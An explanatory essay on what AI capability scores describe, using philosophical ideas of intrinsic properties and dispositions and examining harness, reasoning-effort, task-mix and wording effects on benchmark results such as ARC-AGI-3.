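# What AI capability scores describe: properties of models or relations to benchmarks

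## What a capability score is and what makes a property intrinsic

An AI capability score is a number that expresses how well an AI system can do some kind of work, such as answering exam questions or writing programs. Developers publish these scores when they release a system, and lawmakers have begun to use them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Most scores depend partly on something outside the model, such as a set of tasks, rival models or a group of people, even though "the model scores 60%" is worded like a plain fact about the model, such as its size. Does the score then describe the model, or a relation between the model and those other things? Philosophers developed tools for such questions by studying masses, weights and fragile glasses,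 and these tools apply to AI scores with little adjustment.

### Models, benchmarks and scores

A model, here, is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. The results of many models on the same benchmark form a grid, which Truong and Koyejo (2025) call the response matrix in *AI Measurement Science*. Each row is a model, each column is an item, and each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy, the most common score, is the average of a row. One of their grids, from a public leaderboard of open language models, has 4,416 rows and 21,176 columns, so each model's accuracy summarizes about twenty thousand marks in a single number.

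Truong and Koyejo call this scoring, and they hold that measuring also requires an account of how the property produces the number. People trust the height of the mercury in a thermometer as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. AI evaluators often have no comparable account of how an ability produces right answers.

Salaudeen and colleagues break the path from test to conclusion into steps, using the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example. A set of olympiad problems is the instrument, and "the system answers 15 of 20 correctly" is a measurement. Concluding from this that the system is proficient at competition algebra is an evaluation, and saying that it reasons about mathematics at a human level is a claim. We can directly observe accuracy on the problems in a given textbook but not mathematical reasoning, so a claim about reasoning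 needs much more evidence than a claim about accuracy on those problems.

Part of that gap is the difference between performance and capability. Performance is the set of results a system obtained on particular tasks under particular conditions, and capability is what the system can do. In *Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed, Escobar and colleagues distinguish the two by whether they change with the mix of examples. Performance does, but capability should not. In their example, a person or program that can handle simple negation keeps that capability when the test is filled with double negations, even though the score falls.

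Suppose a model gets 95% of simple negations right and 25% of double negations. It scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 81% on a test with four simple negations for every double one. The model is the same in both cases, and there is no more reason to call one score its capability with negation than the other.

### The duplicate test

Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it because of what that thing itself is like, and extrinsic, or more loosely relational, if the thing has it partly because of how other things are. The standard examples are mass, which is intrinsic, and weight, which is extrinsic. A sack of flour's weight depends partly on the planet beneath it, and the same sack weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon, though its mass is unchanged.

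The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) quotes a 1983 test from David Lewis, whose wording later writers usually start from. If a thing has an intrinsic property, then so does any perfect duplicate of it, whereas duplicates in different surroundings will differ in their extrinsic properties. Suppose Anna is the tallest person in her village, and a perfect copy of her lives in a village of basketball players. The copy has Anna's height but is nowhere near the tallest person there, so Anna's height passes the test and being the tallest does not.

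The test has to compare duplicates in different surroundings, because a copy of Anna standing next to her in her own village would tie with her. It also has to include merely possible duplicates in merely possible settings. Anna presumably has no perfect duplicate among actual people, so a test limited to them would find no pair that differed, and every property of hers would pass by default.

A thing can also gain or lose an extrinsic property without itself changing. When Socrates died, Xanthippe became a widow, but the change took place in Socrates. The philosopher Peter Geach called what happened to Xanthippe a "mere Cambridge" change, because the only difference was that a new description became true of her.

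But a property can involve a comparison and still be intrinsic. Having longer legs than arms, as most people do, is a relation between parts of one person, and a duplicate of that person would have it too. So "relational" works as the opposite of "intrinsic" only when the relation is to something outside the thing.

Lewis's test is circular if a perfect duplicate is explained in the obvious way, as a thing that shares all the original's intrinsic properties. Lewis and Langton (1999), in *Defining ‘intrinsic’*, avoided this circularity by starting from Jaegwon Kim's proposal that an intrinsic property is one a thing could have with nothing else in existence. Being alone meets Kim's condition but is plainly not intrinsic. They therefore required that a thing could have the property alone, lack it alone, have it in company, and lack it in company. Being a cube meets all four conditions, but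 being alone fails the third because nothing in company is alone.

Contrived either-or properties still pass this test, such as being either a cube that is alone or a non-cube that is not alone. So Lewis and Langton set aside disjunctive properties at this stage, along with properties that everything must have or must lack, and call the rest basic intrinsic properties. Two things are duplicates if they have the same basic intrinsic properties, and a property is intrinsic if duplicates never differ in it.

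For AI models the circle is less of a worry in practice, because engineers make duplicates every day. They copy the model's files bit for bit and run the copy on the same kind of machine. (Whether the prompts and tools around those files belong to the thing that gets copied is a separate matter, and the answer affects which scores the copy shares.)

### Dispositions, and the key to Shoemaker's door

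A capability also differs from a mass in that it concerns what a system would do, and a model can have it even when nobody is running it. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. A glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard, and "fragile" refers to a manifestation, breaking, that would follow a stimulus, such as a knock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), no actual behaviour is ever necessary for an object to have the dispositions it has. Defining "it can" as "it would if" runs into difficulties, though, for both fragility and abilities. Things with the same disposition can also differ inside. Some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules. Similarly, two models with quite different internals could be equally good at arithmetic.

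Many philosophers have assumed that dispositions are intrinsic. Lewis held that exact duplicates have the same dispositions if they are subject to the same laws of nature. He needed the condition about laws because, under different laws, a perfect copy of a fragile glass might bend when struck and spring back.

The best-known case against this view is Sydney Shoemaker's 1980 example of his front door key. The key has the power to open his door, but it loses this power if somebody fits a different lock, even though nothing has happened to the key. A defender of intrinsic dispositions can reply that the key's only relevant disposition was to open locks of a certain type. It still has that disposition, and the type of lock on Shoemaker's door is a fact about the door.

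Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that the reply fails and that extrinsic dispositions are common. Her examples include weight, visibility and vulnerability. A town, for instance, can stop being vulnerable to raiders when an ally stations troops on the road outside, even though nothing within its walls has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes examples like hers as hard to dismiss. Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017) rejects both the examples and McKitrick's definition, partly on the ground that an object intuitively keeps its dispositions even in a world that contains nothing else.

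Such cases can also be described as the joint result of two dispositions. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) takes up C. B. Martin's point that dispositions can come in pairs, where each of two things is disposed to respond to the other and they produce the response jointly, as a key and a lock do when they turn together. On this description, a right answer on a benchmark is the joint product of a model that can answer and an item that such a model can answer.

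McKitrick seems to be right, if only because "vulnerable" and "visible" are such ordinary words for what would happen to a thing. But for AI scores, who is right matters less than the distinction both sides rely on. The description "opens locks with this pattern of pins" stays true of the key whatever happens to the door, while "opens whatever lock is on the front door" can become false if the lock is changed. The two sides disagree about whether the second description describes a genuine disposition of the key, but they agree about which duplicates of the key it would be true of.

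### Three questions that run together

Someone who asks whether a score is "really about the model" may be asking any of these:

- Does the model have the property by itself, so that every duplicate would share it?
- Does measuring the property need something besides the model?
- Does the number need a reference, as a length needs the metre?

The sack of flour has its mass by itself, even though finding out the mass takes a balance or some other equipment, and stating it as "two kilograms" takes an agreed definition of the kilogram. Neither the equipment nor the agreement makes mass a relation between the sack and a balance. Being the tallest, by contrast, depends on other people's heights, yet it needs no unit, since two villagers can settle it by standing back to back.

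These questions are easy to confuse. The need for a benchmark to produce a score is a fact about how people find something out, and it does not show that the score cannot describe the model. Conversely, a model's files have a definite internal structure, but this does not show that a given score describes that structure.

### Four statements about one model

Suppose a developer says that a new model would solve 60% of a specific, fixed task set, ranks first, beats the median human, and has an index value of 150.

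If a model would solve 60% of an exact, fixed task set, so would every duplicate of it. This property looks relational because its description mentions a benchmark, but a copy in a laboratory where nobody has heard of the benchmark would still solve 60% of those items if somebody set them under the same conditions. (Where a model's answers vary from run to run, 60% is its average over many runs.) The task set specifies which disposition the speaker means, as the pattern of pins specifies which locks a key will open.

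This holds only if "exact" and "fixed" are taken literally. If the developer had named only "the current edition" of some benchmark, the score could change while the model stayed the same, as in Shoemaker's front door example, because the benchmark's maintainers could replace the items. A full list of questions, answers and marking rules also avoids a problem with the duplicate test. Properties that involve one particular thing, such as being next to Clinton, automatically fail that test, because a duplicate can exist where that thing is absent. The full list describes a kind of benchmark, so any copy of it will do.

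The tense of the verb also matters. "Solved 60% last Tuesday" describes a performance in the model's history. A copy made this morning has no such history, so that statement is false of the copy, while "would solve 60%" is true of both the copy and the original.

None of this makes the 60% a capability in the sense of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. The model that would get 60% on the even mix of negations would also get 81% on the easier mix, and every duplicate of it would get the same two scores. A model has as many dispositions of this kind as there are possible task sets, and most of them interest no one.

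A model's rank is not intrinsic to it, because rank depends on which other models it is compared with. If a rival releases a stronger model, the model that ranked first drops to second, even though its files and the answers it would give stay the same. This is a mere Cambridge change, like Xanthippe becoming a widow when Socrates died. Similarly, an exact duplicate of the model would not rank first in a stronger field. Rank may still be what a customer most wants to know, since a customer has to choose from the models that exist.

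"It beats the median human" also depends on something outside the model, the reference population it is compared with. If the model scores 60% on the task set and the median member of the original panel scores 55%, the statement is true. It would be false for a panel of specialists with a median of 70%, and it might become false if the original panel were coached for a month. Replacing it with "it would score above 55%" gives a statement that is true of every duplicate of the model but no longer compares the model with people.

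The statement "Its index value is 150" depends on a choice of scale. An index of this sort combines results from several benchmarks into one number per model. Its designers choose the zero point and the size of a unit, for instance by assigning round values to two well-known models, the anchors, and placing all the others relative to them. A different choice would have worked equally well. Doubling every value and then subtracting 100 would move the model at 150 to 200 and one at 130 to 160, but the models, their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them would stay the same. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

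So the figure of 150 depends on a convention. That answers the question about a reference, but not whether the model has, by itself, some quantity that the convention labels, as water has a temperature under either scale. The index is a harder case than the thermometer because its anchors are other models. Even for mass, philosophers dispute whether the amounts or the comparisons between them are more fundamental.

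### Three readings of a capability score

On the realist reading, a model has a capability in some amount before anyone tests it, and a good score tracks that amount. Truong and Koyejo build on a realist standard from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results.

On the operationalist reading, a capability is whatever the measuring procedure measures, so a different procedure defines a different capability. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued for this view of scientific concepts in 1927, using length as his main example. Perrier (2025) comes close to it in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, where he argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose.

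On the deflationary reading, "capability" is a convenient word for summarizing various measures, such as percentages and rankings, and any patterns among them, rather than a name for some further quantity.

Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has models that fit these readings fairly well. Truong and Koyejo describe three of them by asking what it could mean to say that an AI model has a reasoning ability of 2.3. Under classical test theory, 2.3 is the average score the AI model would get over many parallel versions of the test. This definition refers only to testing, so it is the closest of the three to operationalism. Under item response theory, 2.3 is the AI model's position on a hidden scale of ability, and this ability and the difficulty of each item together produce the pattern of right and wrong answers. Network models include no hidden ability. Results on different items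 influence one another directly, and 2.3 summarises the resulting pattern. Truong and Koyejo stress that these are rival accounts of what exists, and that the data are often not enough to tell them apart.

The duplicate test also cannot distinguish between these positions, because a realist, an operationalist and a deflationist can all agree that every copy of the model would solve 60% of one set of negations and 81% of another. They disagree about whether a single quantity in the model explains both figures.

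## Which system a score belongs to: weights, prompts and tools

A language model's files consist mostly of its weights, the numbers that the developer set by training it. Testing the weights requires other software to turn each question into a form they can process, turn the output back into text and, in longer tasks, do so many times. Two exact copies of the weights can get very different scores if that software differs. So before asking whether duplicates of a system would share its score, we have to say what the system includes.

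### From the weights to a score

Harding and Sharadin explain in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that the core of a language model is a function that takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a number for every token in the model's vocabulary. Higher numbers mean likelier continuations. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the function runs, and a sampling procedure then turns the numbers into probabilities and picks a token. That token is added to the list, and the cycle repeats.

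Developers usually add other components around this core. A system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's first message, such as an instruction to be helpful. Content filters block some requests and some answers. For longer tasks, a harness, which many researchers call a "scaffold", runs the model in a loop. It gives the model tools, such as a browser or a way to run code, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Because the core function keeps nothing between calls, the harness also controls how much of the earlier work goes into the next input.

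The evaluator also decides how many attempts the model gets. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.2% on a reverse-engineering benchmark "within four attempts". A model with an even chance of solving each task on each independent attempt would score 50% with one attempt and about 94% with four. The computing budget can also affect the score. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before they answer, and more effort costs more money.

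### When a model "can" do something

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This is a version of the "it would if" analysis of dispositions, which philosophers have long applied to people. Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. To apply this to a language model, they have to say what counts as success, what conditions the model works under, how reliable it must be, and what trying could mean for a program.

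Suppose the capability is adding two-digit numbers. The evaluator's queries are pairs of numbers, and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum. The same query can be turned into different inputs, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "Add 23 to 34." The rule for turning queries into inputs is one of the background conditions, along with the tokenizer, the sampling procedure and anything else around the core function. Kevin's background conditions include the lighting and how long he may look at each vase. He does not lose his ability when somebody dims the lights, and similarly, a model that fails with one prompt may still have the capability.

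The reliability requirement rules out success by luck. A program that picked every token at random would occasionally print 57 after "23 + 34", but nobody would say it can add. The model therefore has to succeed across a range of queries. Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold, since the right one depends on the capability. For example, an evaluator may worry if a model writes hate speech even once.

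But reliable success can also be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorized the labels of the vases in the test, or he might be sorting them by wear when the forgeries happen to be the most worn. Harding and Sharadin therefore count a model as trying to add only if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. They do not claim that the model has intentions. They suggest a test that needs only the model's behaviour:

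- If the evaluator makes a change that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, the output should change.
- If the evaluator makes a change that does not matter, such as replacing "+" with "plus", the output should stay the same.

A model told to always print 57 gets 23 + 34 right, but it fails the test because it still prints 57 when 23 is changed to 24. A model told to print a random number between 50 and 60 might also print 57, but it fails because its answer is liable to change when only the question's wording changes.

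The evaluator gives the model many queries under several sets of background conditions and discards any output that fails the test for whether the model was trying. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one of those sets of conditions.

Discarding outputs is the riskiest step. If a model attempted only 5 of 100 queries and got all 5 right, discarding the other 95 outputs would give it a perfect record. Harding and Sharadin warn against ascribing a capability based on such a narrow range. A model that never tries is a harder case, because no output is left that could count against it. They imagine safety training so effective that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. We would want to say that the training removed the ability, even though "it would succeed if it tried" may still be true. One repair they borrow from work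 on human abilities is to require that the model have some practically available action by which it would succeed.

The behavioural test also has limits. Two explanations can predict the same outputs in every condition, and for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters. Harding and Sharadin think that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal workings in such cases.

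### Fair conditions for two models

Harding and Sharadin argue that testing two models with the same prompts and software can be unfair, because the same conditions can hold one model back more than another. Similarly, a race between two runners in the same size of shoe is a fair test of speed only if the shoes fit both. They recommend finding the conditions under which each model does best.

The danger is that somebody will choose conditions that solve the problem for the model, such as a prompt that contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model repeating information from its prompt is not trying to solve the problem, so those outputs do not count. This seems right when the prompt contains the answer, but it is less clear when the prompt contains a detailed method, because the model is then trying to solve the problem but somebody else has done part of the thinking.

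### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which means its weights and architecture. They treat everything else as background conditions, mainly because evaluators vary everything else. This choice also gives sensible answers in awkward cases. If a company puts a perfect content filter on a model that can write malware, the filtered system cannot produce malware, but the model still has the capability, which the filter only masks. If the company instead retrains the weights, however slightly, Harding and Sharadin count the result as a new model.

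They generalize this into what they call the fixed point perspective, on which it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it constant across all evaluations of that model.

This makes the boundary depend on evaluators' habits. Harding and Sharadin don't count the tokenizer as part of the model, even though developers train a model with one tokenizer and nearly everyone uses that tokenizer afterwards. One of their reasons is that researchers found in 2023 that a different tokenization improved results on a set of abstract puzzles. If nobody had tried this, the case for counting the tokenizer as part of the model would have been stronger, even though the models themselves would have been the same.

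The rule can also give different answers for different evaluators. Outside evaluators may be unable to switch off a commercial model's content filter, so for them it is constant, while the developer's staff can test with and without it. Evaluators' habits also differ. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) counts GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort as two models, whereas others treat effort as a setting of one model.

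Harding and Sharadin accept that the boundary is largely conventional, and that people should draw it wherever it best serves evaluation. This concession is not very damaging. Suppose a car stops within 40 metres on a particular kind of tyre. If the tyres are part of the car, every duplicate of the car would stop within 40 metres. If they are not, every duplicate would do so when fitted with tyres of that kind. Moving the boundary changes the wording, but not which combinations of car and tyres would stop in time.

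The same holds for weights and harnesses. A score can belong to the whole system, or it can describe what the weights would do in an exact type of harness. Duplicates share the score in either case. Problems arise when the harness is left out, which is easy to do under the fixed point rule because people rarely think to mention a condition until someone varies it.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

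ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Its scoring uses human players as a baseline. In September 2026, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness on the same semi-private set of games.

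The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can keep. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue.

OpenAI had already tested both features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,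 and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and in selling the interface it recommends, but it argues reasonably that these settings match how it trains and deploys the model.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands) |
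|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49.8 | $23.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38.2 | $21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48.1 | $19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40.7 | $18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37.3 | $18.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26.1 | $17.3 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Going from none to maximum adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness and 1.9 points in the Provider Adapter. Small differences mean little here because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run.

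ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as comparable across providers because every model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter figure measures how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both figures with labels.

Many people compared scores across the two harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave 99.9% as its headline result on the benchmark, and a widely repeated comparison set this against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, though TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

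TNW's title goes too far the other way, because the 99.9% score depended on both the model and the harness. Retained reasoning and compaction brought Sol to only 38.3%, though on a different set of games, so these features do not produce 99.9% with just any model.

Each score is a property of a system made of Astra and a harness. It also describes the weights, if the description includes the harness and effort level. Every copy of the weights would get about the same two results under the same conditions. "Astra scores 99.9%" and "Astra scores 62.7%" seem to contradict each other only because both omit the harness and effort level.

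On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the 99.9% score is the better evidence of what Astra can do. The Provider Adapter lets the model keep its own thoughts but gives it no information about the games. ARC Prize instead holds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the minimal harness. That is a harder task, since the model has to play well and also decide which notes it will need later.

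Some harnesses contain knowledge of the task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it does not want to measure the intelligence of the people who built them.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and game simulators there. ARC Prize regards the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such tools. But the Standard score also measures a combined performance, since software outside the model has to store the notes and feed them back.

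### Other studies that hold the model fixed

ARC-AGI-3 might be unusual, since its games are long and depend heavily on memory. Several 2026 studies varied the harness on other kinds of tasks, and most also found large effects.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks, with two runs for each combination. The simplest harness had no memory compression, retries or checking of results, and the fullest had all three. Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. GPT-5.4 came first in the simplest harness (55.0%), Kimi K2.6 in the middle one (59.0%) and GLM-5.1 in the fullest (65.5%).

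This is partly because Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that were very different, so the harness was likely to matter more. They do not claim that the ratio holds generally. Some gaps between models are also tiny. Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by half a point in the middle harness, which could easily be chance.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) used a larger grid of five models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, with three runs of each combination. The harness and its fit with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. No harness was best for every model and task. Harnesses usually differed more in how often the model produced an answer than in the quality of its answers to questions it answered under every harness compared. This is a reason to count missing answers separately from wrong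 ones, much as Harding and Sharadin separate non-attempts from failures.

Small tests can exaggerate the effect of the harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's score ranged from 40% to 66.7%, a difference of four tasks, but the noise from using a single trial was about two tasks. Wang and colleagues also cite work on terminal coding in which the harness changed the cost a great deal but the accuracy very little.

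Hardy and colleagues ask how far such effects undermine rankings. They analysed about 30,000 task attempts on nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. For each benchmark they estimated how reliably it ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1, with this formula:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_M}{V_M + V_{MT}/t + V_{MH}/h + V_R/(th)}$$

Here V_M is the variance from lasting differences between models, V_MT is the variance from particular models doing well on particular tasks, V_MH is the variance from particular models suiting particular harnesses, and V_R is the remaining noise. There are t tasks and h harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks every term that is divided by t, but it does not change V_MH/h. If V_MH is as large as V_M and the benchmark uses two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½), or about 0.67, however many tasks there are.

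The same benchmark results can be good evidence about systems but poor evidence about the models inside them. Across nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 when they ranked whole systems, each a model in a particular harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 when they ranked the underlying models. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because six of the benchmarks had just two harnesses and the others had three.

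### One best score or a score for each condition

On a fixed set of tasks, a given set of weights would get an average score s(c) under conditions c. Every copy of the weights has the same function s. ARC Prize's table lists estimates of twelve values of s for Astra. Evaluators who use one standard harness for every model report s under one set of conditions, while those who follow Harding and Sharadin look for the conditions where s is highest.

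The best score anybody has found is useful for judging whether a model can do something at all, such as something dangerous. But it only shows that the model can do at least that well. It also depends on how hard people have looked for a better score, and a developer will usually try harder with its own model than with a rival's. When somebody finds a better prompt, the best known score rises even though the weights haven't changed. Money limits the search too. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more than $17,000, so a strict cap would have ruled out all twelve results.

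The highest value of s also means little without a limit on what c may include. A harness could contain a second, stronger model that did the whole task. Evaluators therefore have to say which conditions they allow, which again means deciding what counts as part of the system.

Reporting s for several conditions avoids having to choose one. It also shows where the ranking of two models reverses, which a single number cannot show. The drawback is that every added condition multiplies the number of runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, with everything else held constant.

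A simpler summary is the average of s over many harnesses, which is close to what Hardy and colleagues mean by the performance of the underlying model. This average depends on which harnesses are included, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to choose them. If the harnesses come from a fixed list, every copy of the weights has the same average. If they are defined as "the harnesses that people use now", the average can change when somebody releases a new harness, just as a model's rank can change when somebody releases a new model.

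## Percentage scores on a fixed set of tasks

Suppose a model in a known harness solves 600 of the 1,000 programming problems in a benchmark. Few people care about those particular problems. People usually use the 60% score to estimate how well the model will do on other programming problems, so the quantity being estimated depends on which other problems they have in mind.

### What a percentage estimates

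The simplest answer comes from statistics. The items in a benchmark are a sample from a larger population of possible items, and the percentage estimates the model's success rate over that whole population. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions for a good estimate:

- The model must be independent of the test items, so the developer can't have trained it on them.
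- The items must be independent draws from a single population.
- There must be enough items.

If a model's success rate over the population is 60%, its score on 100 random items will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and its score on 1,000 by about 1.5.

Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, expresses the same idea for tests of people:

$$\text{observed score} = \text{true score} + \text{error}$$

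The error averages zero over repeated testing with parallel versions of the test and is unrelated to the true score. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that nearly all AI benchmarks implicitly rely on this theory, because they report an average mark and treat every item as equally informative.

The true score is only a model's average over tests of one kind, so the same model has a different true score on a different kind of item.

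### How the mix of tasks changes the score

Suppose model A solves 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, while model B solves 70% of easy items and 50% of hard ones. Their expected scores depend on the mix:

| Share of easy items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 42% | 54% |

If *e* is the share of easy items, A's expected percentage is 30 + 60*e* and B's is 50 + 20*e*. A leads when more than half of the items are easy, and B leads when fewer than half are. These expected scores have no sampling error, so more testing wouldn't settle which model is better.

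The order doesn't always depend on the mix. If A solved 60% of the hard items instead of 30%, it would beat B on both kinds and therefore on every mix. The size of its lead would still depend on the mix, ranging from 10 points with only hard items to 20 points with only easy ones.

By Hernández-Orallo's standard in *Evaluation*, none of A's three scores is its capability, because each depends on the mix of easy and hard items. The pair "90% of easy items, 30% of hard items" is a better candidate, because neither percentage changes with the mix.

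But "hard" is itself a mix. If half of the hard items are long proofs and half are trick questions, A's 30% might be the average of 55% and 5%, and a different balance would change it. We could keep dividing until we had a separate success rate *p* for every single item. The score is then a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Whoever chose the test sets the weights *w*, but the values of *p* are the same for every copy of the system. The list of these values doesn't depend on the mix of tasks, but it gives no information about items that aren't on it. Predicting the model's success on a new item requires some explanation of what makes items difficult. Item response theory estimates difficulty from the results of many models, and demand-based scales rate it using a written rubric.

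A success rate over a whole population of tasks passes the duplicate test if somebody specifies the population exactly, but usually nobody does. For example, "programming problems" could mean student exercises or the repairs that professionals make to large programs, and a model has a different success rate for each.

### Wording and the theory behind a score

Classical test theory treats the gap between the observed and the true score as random. Jo and Wilson consider this fairly reasonable for people but not for AI models, whose results shift systematically with the wording of a question and with other conditions. They write the result on question *i* as

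$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here θ is the model's underlying success rate on the question, *s* is the shift caused by the question's wording, *r* is the shift caused by settings such as how randomly the model picks its words, *g* is the shift caused by context such as the system prompt, and ε is random error.

Adding items reduces random error but not systematic shifts. If a benchmark's writing style lowers a model's score by 5 points, it does so whether the benchmark has 100 items or 10,000. Shifts from wording would average out if the test used a random sample of the ways people naturally phrase each question. But benchmarks usually have one wording per question, all produced by the same people or software, so the shifts may mostly go in one direction.

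Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks to see how large the effect is. One task was to pick the word that rhymes with a given word, and another was to pick the sarcastic one of two sentences. Each task had between 146 and 500 questions. They sampled 20 rewordings of each question, shuffled the answer options where there were any, and compared the average result with the result for the original wording.

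The two results differed by up to 15 percentage points, and which one was higher depended on the model and the task. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower with the original wording than with the rewordings, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model scored higher. So no single correction would fix the benchmark for every model. Some rankings also changed. On a task about judging causes, the smaller of two Qwen models beat the larger with the original wording, as did the smaller of two Gemma models. With the rewordings, the larger model won in both pairs.

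Jo and Wilson also ran a smaller test on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with five rewordings per question. The differences were roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All nine models are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so these numbers show that the problem exists but not how large it is for current systems.

The evaluator decides whether such a shift counts as error. If a Llama model does poorly on one wording of a question about rhymes, every copy of it will do poorly on that wording. The poor result is as much a fact about the model as its success with other wordings. It counts as error only if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can find rhymes however people ask, and even then the evaluator has to decide which wordings are normal.

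Jo and Wilson's main claim is that every score presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable. They analysed the same results under four theories and reached different conclusions about the models' abilities. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but under item response theory its estimated ability was higher on the task with harder questions. Two other theories divide ability into skills. Under one of them, failures at film recommendation count against social reasoning. The other includes world knowledge as a separate skill, so it can attribute some of these failures to missing knowledge, and the models' estimated social reasoning is much higher. Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the theories is the correct one.

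### Construct validity

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe two main accounts of what this involves. On the correspondence account, which includes Borsboom's realist standard, validity belongs to the test. On the argument-based account, which they prefer, validity belongs to the conclusion somebody draws from the results. The evaluator states the conclusion, lists the assumptions that would make it follow from the scores, looks for evidence for and against each assumption, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The same benchmark can therefore be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another.

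ImageNet, for example, is a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. This doesn't mean that the 2015 model would misclassify about 4% of photographs in general. When researchers built a new test set in 2019 by following the original method, the models did about 11% to 14% worse. The original set also has some odd features, such as 120 categories that are breeds of dog, and about a fifth of its images have several plausible labels even though the answer key allows only one.

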